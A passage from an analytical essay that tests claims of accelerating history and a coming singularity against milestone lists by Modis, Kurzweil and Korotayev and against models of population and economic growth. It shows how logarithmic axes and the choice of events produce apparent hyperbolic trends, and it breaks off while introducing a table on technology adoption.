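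Modis replies briefly that he is concerned only with a universe that contains observers, and adds, "In a way, the human point of view is all that counts!" That is a legitimate choice of subject, but it makes the graph a history of human ancestry, so the shrinking gaps do not support a law about evolution in general.

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, questioned whether evolution has a direction. In *Full House* (1996), he argued that people mistake increasing variety for progress. Life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. Its descendants could become simpler or more complex, but they had little room to become simpler, so the most complex organism alive tended to become more complex over time. Most living things remained bacteria. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random between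 a wall and a gutter, and ends up in the gutter without aiming for it because the wall blocks the other way.

Gould cited as evidence work by the biologist Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. A list of milestones would not show this, because it includes the first vertebrate and the first primate but not the many parasites that lost organs their ancestors had.

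A defender of the curve can accept most of this, because an envelope curve follows only the best performer and Gould agreed that the maximum had risen. His account does not, however, explain acceleration. In the simplest random walk, a typical walker needs four times as long to get twice as far, so the record should rise more and more slowly. If biological evolution really accelerated, it needed some further cause, such as the feedback between diversity and complexity. But the case of the dog shows how a list can appear to accelerate without any such cause, and milestone lists alone are not enough to distinguish real acceleration from apparent acceleration.

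Gould's other objection applies to curves that join biology to technology. He thought culture did make directional progress, but by different means from biological evolution. People pass what they have learned straight to the next generation, whereas animals do not inherit what their parents acquired. Separate cultures can also exchange inventions, while species that have split rarely merge again. Gould thought these differences explained why human culture changes so much faster than bodies do, and he saw them as a reason not to call both processes evolution.

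Choosing a criterion before choosing the events would answer part of the objection about selection. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry did this in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which looks for changes in how living things store and pass on information. Their list includes the genetic code and human language, but flowering plants and orangutans do not qualify. They did not take the list as evidence of a general drive toward complexity, and wrote elsewhere that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex. Their criterion makes it possible to debate whether an event belongs on the list, which is hard when the only requirement is importance.

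### Why Modis expects change to slow down

Modis reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's, even though Kurzweil used his data. He fitted two curves to the complexity of successive milestones: an exponential and the growth rate of an S-curve, which rises to a peak and then falls symmetrically. The second curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent compared with 30 percent for the exponential. He also thought the exponential defied common sense because it put all future milestones within the following 26 years.

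On the S-curve, the rate of change peaked around 1990, and Modis expected the next milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152. He also tried the method on a list of 13 transitions by Richard Coren, who had studied evolution as a transfer of information. The peak for that list came around 1860, before the telephone, the car and the computer. Modis called the agreement between the two dates exceptionally good for such a short list, but conceded that it had to be partly luck. The 130-year gap is small compared with the age of the universe, but large for anyone who wants to know whether change is slowing down now.

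In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis revisited the forecast with about twenty more years of data. The exponential had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. He now put the S-curve's next milestone at about 2033, apparently by counting the same 38 years from the Internet milestone of 1995.

Modis (2025) then added artificial intelligence to the list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, treating it as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expecting the next one in 2050–2052. His 2026 article dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the update had forecast. That date puts the milestone 28 years after the Internet, between the 38 years on the S-curve and the roughly 13 on the exponential.

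The same entry also covers "big data" and social media. Facebook passed 100 million users in 2008, the year the exponential curve had implied for the first milestone. If Modis had listed social media separately, the curve's first forecast would have looked correct. His test of the two curves therefore depends on the same kind of judgement as compiling the lists did.

The 2026 list has 14 milestones, all from human prehistory and history, so the objections to including biology mostly do not apply to it. The three latest gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years, and the last is the shortest on the list. By this measure, change had not slowed, but its acceleration had weakened. From the taming of fire to the mid-twentieth century, the gaps shrank by an average factor of about 2.5 at each step. Of the two steps since then, the first left the gap unchanged and the second shrank it by a factor of 1.6. This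 is some evidence for Modis's view, but it rests on two intervals.

Modis supports this with an analogy. Cream on top of coffee is simple to describe, and so is coffee with the cream fully mixed in, but the swirls in between are complex. He suggests that society is now at the swirling stage. He adds that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997 and that his complexity curve follows it by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn takes to grow up. He describes the milestone method as an approximate heuristic. Korotayev also expects a slowdown, partly because world population growth left its accelerating path in the early 1970s.

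No data yet support the predicted decline. In 2002 Modis fitted a curve to 27 points, and it peaked at milestone 27.9. In 2026 he fitted one to 13 points, and it peaked at 13.7. Both times every point was on the rising side, and the falling side came from the symmetry of the formula. If society's complexity does peak, the milestones so far don't show that it must then fall as fast as it rose.

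## What logarithmic axes do to a milestone graph

The dots on "Countdown to Singularity" fall close to a straight line, and Kurzweil took this as evidence that change has been speeding up since life began. But an event's age and the wait until the next event, the two quantities on the graph, depend on each other. The next event also lies in the past, so the wait can't be longer than the age, and no dot can lie above the diagonal where the two are equal.

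A dot can lie below the diagonal, but it will be far below only if two events are very close together relative to their age. An event from 1,000 years ago would need a successor within a century for its dot to be a factor of ten below. A compiler who has about 25 events to cover billions of years can't include many such pairs.

### Why the slope is 1 whatever the events are

Suppose a compiler spreads the events evenly over a logarithmic timeline, so that each is k times closer to the present than the one before. If an event has age A, the next has age A/k, and the wait between them is

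A − A/k = (1 − 1/k) × A

In logarithms, this becomes

log(wait) = log(age) + log(1 − 1/k)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1. (Kurzweil's axis runs from old to recent, so his line slopes down.) The value of k affects only the height of the line, and not by much. If k is 2, each wait is half the age, and if k is 10, each wait is nine-tenths of the age. Those two lines are a factor of 1.8 apart, which is about a quarter of a tenfold step on the axis.

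A line with a slope of 1 appears when somebody has spaced the events in proportion to their age. American presidential elections, which come every four years, would instead form a horizontal row on the same graph.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a post on the blog Deep Freeze 9, gave this derivation four months after Kurzweil's book came out. It argued that people who compile such lists usually do space events this way, because they want to cover a very long period and still include recent events that matter to their readers. Recorded history would be too thin to see on an ordinary timeline of four billion years, so they use powers of ten. The blogger thought that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many great events for the previous century as people now list for the twentieth, whereas a modern compiler reduces the sixteenth century to "the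 Reformation".

The post tested the idea by plotting wait against age for Modis's milestones on ordinary axes, and reported an R² of 0.7, meaning that a fitted line accounts for 70% of the variation. The 27 dates Modis published in 2003 give an R² above 0.99 on the same axes, so the blogger probably used somewhat different data. Neither figure is a good test, because the four or five oldest events determine almost the whole result on ordinary axes.

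### Modis's dates and Korotayev's formula

Modis's 27 milestones run from ten billion years ago to five years ago, counted back from 2000. If they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, each would be k times as old as the next, where k is (10 billion ÷ 5)^(1/26), or about 2.28. The wait from each milestone to the next would then be 56 percent of the earlier one's age. The rate of change, in milestones per year, would be one divided by the wait, or about 1.8 divided by the age. This calculation uses only the first date, the last date and the number of milestones.

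The actual waits range from 34 percent of the age (from the first mammals to the first flowering plants) to 90 percent (from the 1950 milestone to the Internet). Their geometric average gives a rate of 1.9 divided by the age.

Korotayev fitted a curve to the same dates in 2018, and republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025). He followed Panov in plotting the rate instead of the wait. He then looked for the end date that let a power law fit best, and found

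rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The fitted exponent was 1.003, which he rounded to 1, and R² was 0.999. Panov's list gave almost the same formula, 1.886/(2027 − t), with an exponent of 1.01 and the same R².

His constant of 2.054 is fairly close to the 1.8 for an evenly spaced list. Uneven spacing raises the figure to 1.9, counting from 2029 instead of 2000 raises it to 1.97, and the slightly larger exponent accounts for the rest.

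Korotayev thinks the formula makes good sense. It gives about one milestone per thousand years 2,000 years before the end date and one per century 200 years before it, with the rate rising tenfold whenever the distance falls tenfold. But this only restates that each wait between milestones is about half the remaining time. The formula's constant mostly reflects how many events the compiler wanted to include. The table shows lists evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, all running from ten billion years ago to five years ago.

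| Entries on the list | k | Milestones per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.2 | 1.2 ÷ age |
| 27 | 2.3 | 1.8 ÷ age |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.8 ÷ age |
| 100 | 1.2 | 5.1 ÷ age |

Someone who lists 100 events therefore finds evolution moving about four times as fast as someone who lists 14. The two constants in Korotayev's formulas are similar partly because Modis and Panov chose lists of similar length (27 and 20 entries).

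Korotayev's analysis does refute one of Kurzweil's claims, that the acceleration is exponential. The best-fitting exponential for Modis's dates has an R² of only 0.28. It grows so slowly, by a factor of about 2.7 every billion years, that it is practically flat for all of human history and gives one milestone every 140,000 years at present. The milestones follow a hyperbola instead. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a graph of a hyperbola a few pages after his milestone chart without noticing that they had the same shape.

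### Why an R² of 0.999 is weak evidence

The R² of 0.999, which would be impressive for most historical data, comes largely from the nine orders of magnitude spanned by the ages on Modis's list. The wait from one milestone to the next can't exceed the age of the earlier one, so the waits have to shrink along with the ages. An error of a factor of two hardly matters when the total range is a factor of a hundred million.

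Dates scattered at random on a logarithmic timeline would also produce a close fit. For 27 such dates between ten billion and five years ago, the expected spread of the gaps implies an R² of about 0.97. The real list fits better because its entries are more evenly spaced, but Modis's method of taking one milestone from each logarithmically widening bucket explains much of that even spacing.

Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) identifies the same two problems in Kurzweil's own chart. A log-log graph makes large differences look small, since doubling or halving a value barely moves its dot. The chart also combines the telephone, electricity and radio into one event. Each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer, and listing them separately, about 15 years apart, would have spoiled the line. Fifteen years is only about an eighth of the age of these inventions, so their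 dots would have been at roughly a quarter of the value the line predicts, a visible gap even on log-log axes. The line stays straight because compilers merge events that are too close together relative to how long ago they happened.

R² is also almost useless for choosing the end date. For Modis's dates, it is 0.9986 with ages counted back from 2000, 0.9989 from 2029, and 0.9984 from 2100. The billions of years at the start of the list account for nearly all of the close fit but provide almost no information about when the curve ends. Moving the end from 2000 to 2029 adds 13 percent to the age of the Industrial Revolution, less than 0.3 percent to the age of agriculture, and nothing noticeable to anything older.

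### How the last two dates determine the end

A simple formula shows where the end date does come from. If g is the last gap on the list, and later gaps keep shrinking by a factor of k, the remaining gaps add up to

g/k + g/k² + g/k³ + … = g/(k − 1)

The last gap on Modis's list is the 45 years from 1950 to 1995. With k at 2.28, the remaining gaps add up to 35 years, which puts the end in 2030, within a year of Korotayev's full calculation. With a k of this size, the time from the last event to the end is always about four-fifths of the last gap. Compilers tend to finish with a recent event, and the last two events are usually a few decades apart, so the curve will seem to end within a few decades of whenever they are writing.

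We can test this by moving Modis's list back a century. We keep his 24 milestones up to the Industrial Revolution, which he dates to 1775, and add three that a compiler in 1900 might have chosen: the telegraph in 1837, the telephone and electric light around 1877, and radio and X-rays in 1895. The list again has 27 entries and runs from roughly ten billion years to five years before 1900, so k is still 2.28 and the rate is still about 1.8 divided by the age. A fit like Korotayev's has an R² of 0.999 and puts the end in about 1912.

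Technology Liberation Front did a shorter version of this exercise for 1906, with six inventions from the printing press to radio. The post joked that humans seemed due to transcend biology around 1945, though its dates point to about 1911. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who sees Western printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and who concludes that history will converge in 1540.

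| Compiled in | Last two dates | k | Implied end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1525, imagined by Schmidhuber | 1492, 1516 | 2.0 | 1540 |
| 1900, the list above | 1877, 1895 | 2.3 | 1909 |
| 1906, imagined by Technology Liberation Front | 1876, 1894 | 2.1 | 1911 |
| 2000, by Modis | 1950, 1995 | 2.3 | 2030 |

The first three lists are modern inventions, made by people who already knew the point they wanted to make. A real forecast from the period is better evidence, and Korotayev mentions one in a footnote. Henry Adams used two methods in 1909, five years after the date of his chapter on acceleration, to calculate when human history would reach a singularity. One gave 1921 and the other 2025. Korotayev highlights 2025 because it is close to his own date, but 1921 is what we would expect if the compiler were biased towards the present.

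Schmidhuber has his own list, on which the intervals between events halve at each step from the spread of modern humans to the World Wide Web and converge around 2040. He advises readers to treat the list with caution because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence himself, so he may have picked out patterns that suit him. He also suggests that people and societies in general may give the same amount of memory to each of a series of intervals that get exponentially longer further back. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as those from four to eight, with only a few memories surviving from each interval, and any history written this way would appear to accelerate towards its author's own time.

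In 2012, Modis raised the same doubt about his own work in a contribution to a book on the singularity, over what he describes as the editor's vehement objections. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern.

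In 2025 he gave a partial answer. He argued that the very greatest milestones should be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six most recent ones, from the Renaissance onward, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything of that importance. This is a reasonable reason to think no recent milestones are missing, but overrating recent events is the more likely error, because nobody yet knows which of them will still seem great in 500 years. His answer also implies that the older milestones add very little to the forecast.

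### Breakthroughs every week

Kurzweil's first chart stops about thirty years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Kevin Drum, a blogger who accepted most of Kurzweil's case for intelligent machines, extended the line to a month before he was writing. He found that inventions as important as the computer should have been arriving about a week apart. (The formula for Modis's list gives a similar wait of about 17 days after an event one month ago.) On this reading, Drum wrote, the Singularity should have been imminent, not forty years away.

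Kurzweil replied by email: "It isn't valid to extend a log-log plot." He explained that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. A logarithmic axis of time before the present can't continue into the future. Forecasters should use a semi-log graph and check that the trend won't run into a limit.

Kurzweil is right that a logarithmic axis can't show the present, which has an age of zero, or future events, which would have negative ages. But Drum extended the line only from thirty years ago to one month ago, which the axis allows, and the result was clearly false. In his reply, Kurzweil does not explain why the line should be a fair summary of four billion years and fail for the following thirty. The reason is the bias in selecting events, since nobody compiling a history of the world includes an event from every recent month.

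The reply also means that the chart supports much less of the book's argument. If the chart can't support a forecast, then "Countdown to Singularity" is a misleading title, as Technology Liberation Front pointed out, despite considering Drum's extension a little unfair. The milestones also don't form a straight line on the kind of graph Kurzweil recommends, and Korotayev found an R² of 0.28 for that exponential fit. In his email, Kurzweil referred instead to a chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and other communication technologies.

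### Is the singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, builds a broader argument on Drum's extended chart. Kelly writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in that year. The same would have been true when people invented radio or built the first cities. Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

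He makes two claims here, and the one about exponential growth on ordinary axes is correct. An exponential curve always looks nearly vertical at its right-hand edge and nearly flat before that. If someone extends the graph by ten years and rescales it, the old vertical part becomes flat and a new vertical part appears at the right. Kelly reproduces a series of drawings by Philip Winston that show this. The steep part depends on where the graph stops, so it can't mark a special date.

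Kelly also overstates his claim that any log-log graph will show a singularity at time zero, since the row of presidential elections doesn't show one. A true hyperbola also has a fixed end date, which an observer could in principle estimate from any earlier time. If Modis's list is cut off at 1775, the last gap is 314 years and the formula g/(k − 1) gives an end date of around 2020, not 1800, though with such a long gap the estimate could easily be off by a century. Franklin would have got a date close to his own time only if he had compiled his own list, with more events from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He very probably would have, so Kelly's conclusion is still plausible, but it depends on how people select events as well as on the axes.

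The argument also covers only the rate of change. A reader of Kelly's newsletter objected that a singularity might instead be a phase transition, a point at which the rules change suddenly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when water freezes. Kelly agreed and admitted he had conflated the two ideas. He now thinks such a transition could come any day. A milestone graph can't help decide whether he is right, because it shows how often events happened, not what kind they were.

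### What two independent lists can show

Korotayev's strongest defence of the milestones is that Modis and Panov arrived at the same curve independently. The curve also has the same form as an equation for world population growth, which further persuaded him.

This rules out some explanations. Panov can't have copied Modis's errors, and neither could have adjusted his dates to fit a hyperbola he didn't use. But the two lists share the features that determine the formula. Both compilers looked back from around 2000 and wanted to cover at least four billion years with a few dozen events at most. That is enough to give an exponent close to 1 and a constant near 2. Both also put their second-to-last milestone in 1950 and their last in the 1990s, which is enough to put the end early in the twenty-first century.

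Schmidhuber makes a similar objection to the lists in Kurzweil's book. The historians were all contemporaries, so they may well have shared a bias. Lists from different centuries would be a better test. If lists compiled in 1700, 1800 and 1900 had all pointed to the 2020s, the hyperbola would deserve much more confidence. Adams's two dates are the closest thing to such evidence, and only one of them supports the hyperbola, while the other counts against it.

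The agreement on the end date is also weaker than it looks. Panov analysed his own list with a different method and got 2004, which is 23 years earlier than the date Korotayev got from the same events. Sergey Grinchenko, who published a similar calculation in 2001, got 1981. Korotayev himself says he would not take the close match between his dates too seriously, because it involves a good deal of coincidence.

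He reads the end date as a sign that acceleration must stop around then, not that anything will become infinite, and he thinks the slowdown began a few decades ago. Taken literally, his formula for Modis's list implies about five new milestones between 2000 and the start of 2026, each comparable to the transistor or the Internet, but Modis has added one. A real slowdown would explain this, but so would a curve whose shape had always depended on when its compilers were writing.

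### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress this century, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, can be checked against his own assumption that the rate doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, the rate after t years is 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is

(10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

His figure is therefore about a third too high if the rate rises smoothly. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches in its final year gives 20,460, which may be where the 20,000 came from. The difference matters little for such a rough claim. Half of the total falls in the 2090s, so the claim depends mainly on whether the doubling continues for another seven decades.

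The rate of progress can't have doubled every decade for very long in the past either. If it had done so since the year 1000, progress then would have been 2^100 (about 10^30) times slower than in 2000, and nobody would have invented anything in the Middle Ages. Kurzweil can only mean that the rate has recently reached a doubling every decade, but his milestones don't show even that. On Modis's list, the wait after 1900 was 50 years and the wait after 1950 was 45. If the rate had doubled every decade between 1900 and 1950, the second wait would have been about a year and a half.

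Milestones may be the wrong measure, but Kurzweil gives no other that covers progress as a whole. Computing per dollar and the top speed of an airliner both have units, but the first grows far faster than a doubling every decade and the second has hardly changed since the 1960s. An average of the two would depend on how each was weighted. By Kurzweil's rule, the world went through about 73 years' worth of progress between 2000 and 2026, and by 2026 was changing six times as fast as in 2000. Nobody can check this without an agreed unit of overall progress.

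## Checking acceleration against measured history

World population and economic output can be used to check whether history has sped up, because neither series depends on a list of great events. Population has an agreed unit and estimates going back thousands of years. Output is measured in inflation-adjusted dollars, a rougher unit. Both grew faster and faster, with interruptions, until about 1970. Since then, the population growth rate has halved and output growth has stopped accelerating.

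### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an equation for world population in the journal *Science*. Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, N. In the simplest case it is proportional to N:

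dN/dt = aN², so N = 1/[a(T − t)]

This is a hyperbola, with T as its end date. They fitted a slightly more general version to 24 published estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his coauthors gave the end date as Friday, November 13, 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that the day was supposedly von Foerster's birthday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he did not expect an infinite population. Their paper ends by arguing for birth control.

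Population stayed ahead of the equation for decades. A bibliography by Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. But UN and US Census Bureau estimates show that the growth rate had fallen below the curve's much earlier.

| Decade | Yearly growth, equation | Yearly growth, actual | Population at end, equation | Population at end, actual |
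|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010s | 8.9% | 1.2% | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

By 1970 the actual population was above the equation's figure, and it took about 25 years for the equation to catch up. Anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the change in growth a generation late. At the start of 2026 the equation gave about 205 billion people, roughly 25 times the real number.

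The older data never determined the end date well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, points out that an end date around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) derived the same equation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* from two assumptions about how people live and invent. He writes A for the level of technology and p for population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Total output is Ap^α, with α between 0 and 1, and income per person is Ap^(α−1).

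The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: population grows until income per person falls to a subsistence level, y. Solving for population gives

p = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs no more to make if more people use it, so technology grows at a rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Together these give

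growth rate of population = gp/(1−α)

Kremer also tested the idea on societies that had no contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. By 1500 the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their land areas. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This pattern supports the mechanism without relying on a fitted curve, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

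The slowdown in population growth since 1970 contradicts the simple model, but not necessarily the claim that larger populations produce more ideas. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise, and richer people eventually have fewer children.

Growth in his population table, which relies mainly on a 1978 historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, is also less smooth than the equation predicts. Between 4000 and 1000 BC, population rose sevenfold, from 7 to 50 million. The growth rate should have risen sevenfold too, but it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 percent a year. In the first millennium AD, growth averaged about 0.04 percent a year, a third of the rate in the previous millennium, when there were fewer people.

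### Hanson's separate eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would expect long stretches of steady growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a few exponential eras, each much faster than the one before. The faster-growing sector stays a tiny part of the economy for a long time and changes overall growth only once it is large.

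He used a series for world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which began in 1820. For earlier dates, DeLong estimated income from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post on economic history, lists the successive doubling times in a later version of the series. The first doubling after AD 1 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the one after it took 20 years.

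Hanson fitted two versions of his model. One adds four exponentials. The other uses three exponentials and an adjustable constant for how abruptly each era gives way to the next.

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

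The average error was 1.8 percent for Hanson's simple sum and 1.7 percent for his other version, compared with 10 percent for a hyperbola. But each of his versions has eight constants, while a hyperbola has at most three. The ancient estimates also have errors far larger than 2 percent, so part of the close fit is to guesses made by other people.

The version with adjustable transitions, which Hanson preferred, has since done poorly. It has industry overtaking farming in 2020, when the economy should grow at the average of the two eras' rates, about 5.5 percent a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year.

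The hunting-era data have a different problem, which is that they rest on very few figures. One is an estimate of half a million people about 750,000 years ago. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found an apparent arithmetic error in the source of that estimate. The stated density and area multiply to 9.65 million people. This is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so with the corrected figure there would have been no growth between the two dates.

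Hanson put animal brains before hunting as an earlier era. He cited estimates by the palaeontologist Dale Russell that the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years after the Cambrian explosion, and that brain volume relative to body mass to the power 2/3 doubled every 50 million. Adding the rates gives

1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

The largest brain therefore doubled about every 34 million years, or some 16 times in 550 million years. Hanson acknowledged that brain size is not economic output and used it only as a reference. Still, it is a biological series measured in a physical unit, and it grew at a roughly steady rate. That steady growth agrees with the long stretch of evenly spaced events in Modis's milestones and counts against smooth acceleration throughout evolution.

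Hanson calculated that if another era followed with a similar jump in speed, the economy would double every one to three weeks. He had only two or three earlier jumps to base this on.

### Roodman's statistical model

David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were breaks in the trend or just large fluctuations around it. His model for world output, Y, is roughly

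growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here s is the reinvestment rate, and δ, which represents depreciation, is usually negative. B measures how much growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, growth accelerates and can become infinite at a finite date. The effects of shocks persist, so a plague can delay all later growth.

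Roodman used the McEvedy and Jones population figures and Maddison's incomes, and assumed an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC. He filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This gets the Black Death wrong, because incomes in Europe probably rose after it.

For the data since 10,000 BC, the estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Constant exponential growth would require B to be zero, so it is unlikely under this model. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not believe in infinite output, which physics rules out, and read the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

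The model also failed a test described in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to each date and then simulated the next value. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, while growth since 1990 was unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had departed from the earlier pattern.

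The model does even worse on income per person. With the constants that fit world income best, half the simulated histories reach infinity by 6600 BC. For most of history the economy grew because there were more people, not because they were richer, so until the nineteenth century total output accelerated mostly because population did.

### Are the ancient data good enough?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in a 2020 document that nobody knows enough about ancient growth to choose between these shapes. In the online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but thought a messier history was more likely. Growth in each era might have followed no simple pattern but stayed below a rough ceiling that rose from one era to the next.

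Small errors in population estimates become large errors in growth rates. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, which implies growth of 0.0045 percent a year. If the population in 10,000 BC was actually 2 million, growth was four times as fast. If it was 6 million, the population shrank. Roodman used a climate-modelling database in which the uncertainty is plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BC and plus or minus 75 percent for AD 1.

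Roodman tested how such errors would affect B by raising or lowering all the old figures together, with larger changes for earlier dates. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But the test leaves out the more damaging possibility that one estimate is too high and the next too low, which could create or hide an entire era in the data.

In the discussion, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly rejected a growth rate exactly proportional to size, or B = 1, as in Kremer's simple model. Any B above zero still implies acceleration without limit. He also said that comparing how well two curves fit requires stating how the errors behave. He was open to growth in episodes, but pointed out that a series of ever-faster eras could also lead to a singularity.

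Garfinkel is right that the shape of past growth is still uncertain. The growth rate may have risen smoothly, in three steps or in fits and starts. But no plausible error in the population estimates could make them fit a single exponential. If the population had always grown at 1 percent a year, roughly the recent rate, to reach today's 8 billion, it would have been one person in about 250 BC. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history.

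### Fewer inventions per person

Kremer's simple model assumes that inventiveness per person stays constant. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, compared the dates of 7,200 innovations from *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book published in 2004, with world population (The Kurzweil Library, *Entering a dark age of innovation*, 2005). In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he concluded that inventiveness per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. He estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

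Much of the fall in the rate per person comes from population growth. World population quadrupled between 1875 and 1990, so the book would have needed four times as many entries a year just to keep the rate level. A printed book has limited space, so its editors could hardly have included that many, whatever inventors achieved. The rate per person can also fall while the number of inventions each year rises.

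Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that Huebner's list was arbitrary and no basis for measuring innovation. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the milestone lists in the book Kurzweil published that year. *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) reports that Modis took a middle position, consistent with the symmetrical curve he had fitted to his milestones.

Huebner's second measure, US patents per American, does not depend on an editor's choices. Reason's *Creative Accounting* reports that it peaked in 1915, halved by 1985 and recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. By the patent office's figures, US residents alone received about 510 patents per million people in 2019, more than the roughly 430 per million that Americans and foreigners together received in 1915, so 1915 was not a lasting peak. Changes in patent law, including wider protection for software, explain some of the later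 rise, so patent counts can't establish renewed acceleration either.

### Less disruptive papers and patents

A 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure how much new work breaks with old work. If a paper is disruptive, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it built on. If it only adds to earlier work, they should cite both. For each paper, the index is

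(a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only this paper, b the number that cite both it and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. It runs from −1 to 1. With a = 30, b = 50 and c = 20, the index is −0.2.

The researchers measured how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were, using citations from the first five years. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. The average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works each year stayed about the same, but the averages fell because the total number of papers and patents grew so much.

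Holst and colleagues attributed the decline in 2024 to papers with no recorded references. Such a paper scores 1 if anyone cites it, because the database lists no sources that the citing papers could also cite. These entries are more common among older papers, often because the database is incomplete. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they exclude these papers. Another criticism is that reference lists have grown longer. The more sources a paper lists, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them, which lowers the index even if science has not changed.

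Macher, Rutzer and Weder found a similar problem with patents in 2024. The original data left out citations to patents from before 1976, so patents from around 1980 seemed to have few predecessors. Most of the decline disappeared when they restored the missing citations.

The patent result is therefore doubtful, and the size of the decline for papers is still in dispute. Neither result can rule out a growth law for technology, because the index measures how authors cite one another, not how much their work improves technology. But a constant number of breakthroughs a year would be hard to reconcile with a pace of discovery that doubles every decade.

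### Faster adoption and where to start the clock

Kurzweil also measures the pace of change by how quickly people adopt new technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* he counts the years from a technology's introduction until a quarter of Americans used it. The table adds a second count that keeps his end dates but always starts when the public could first buy the product or service.

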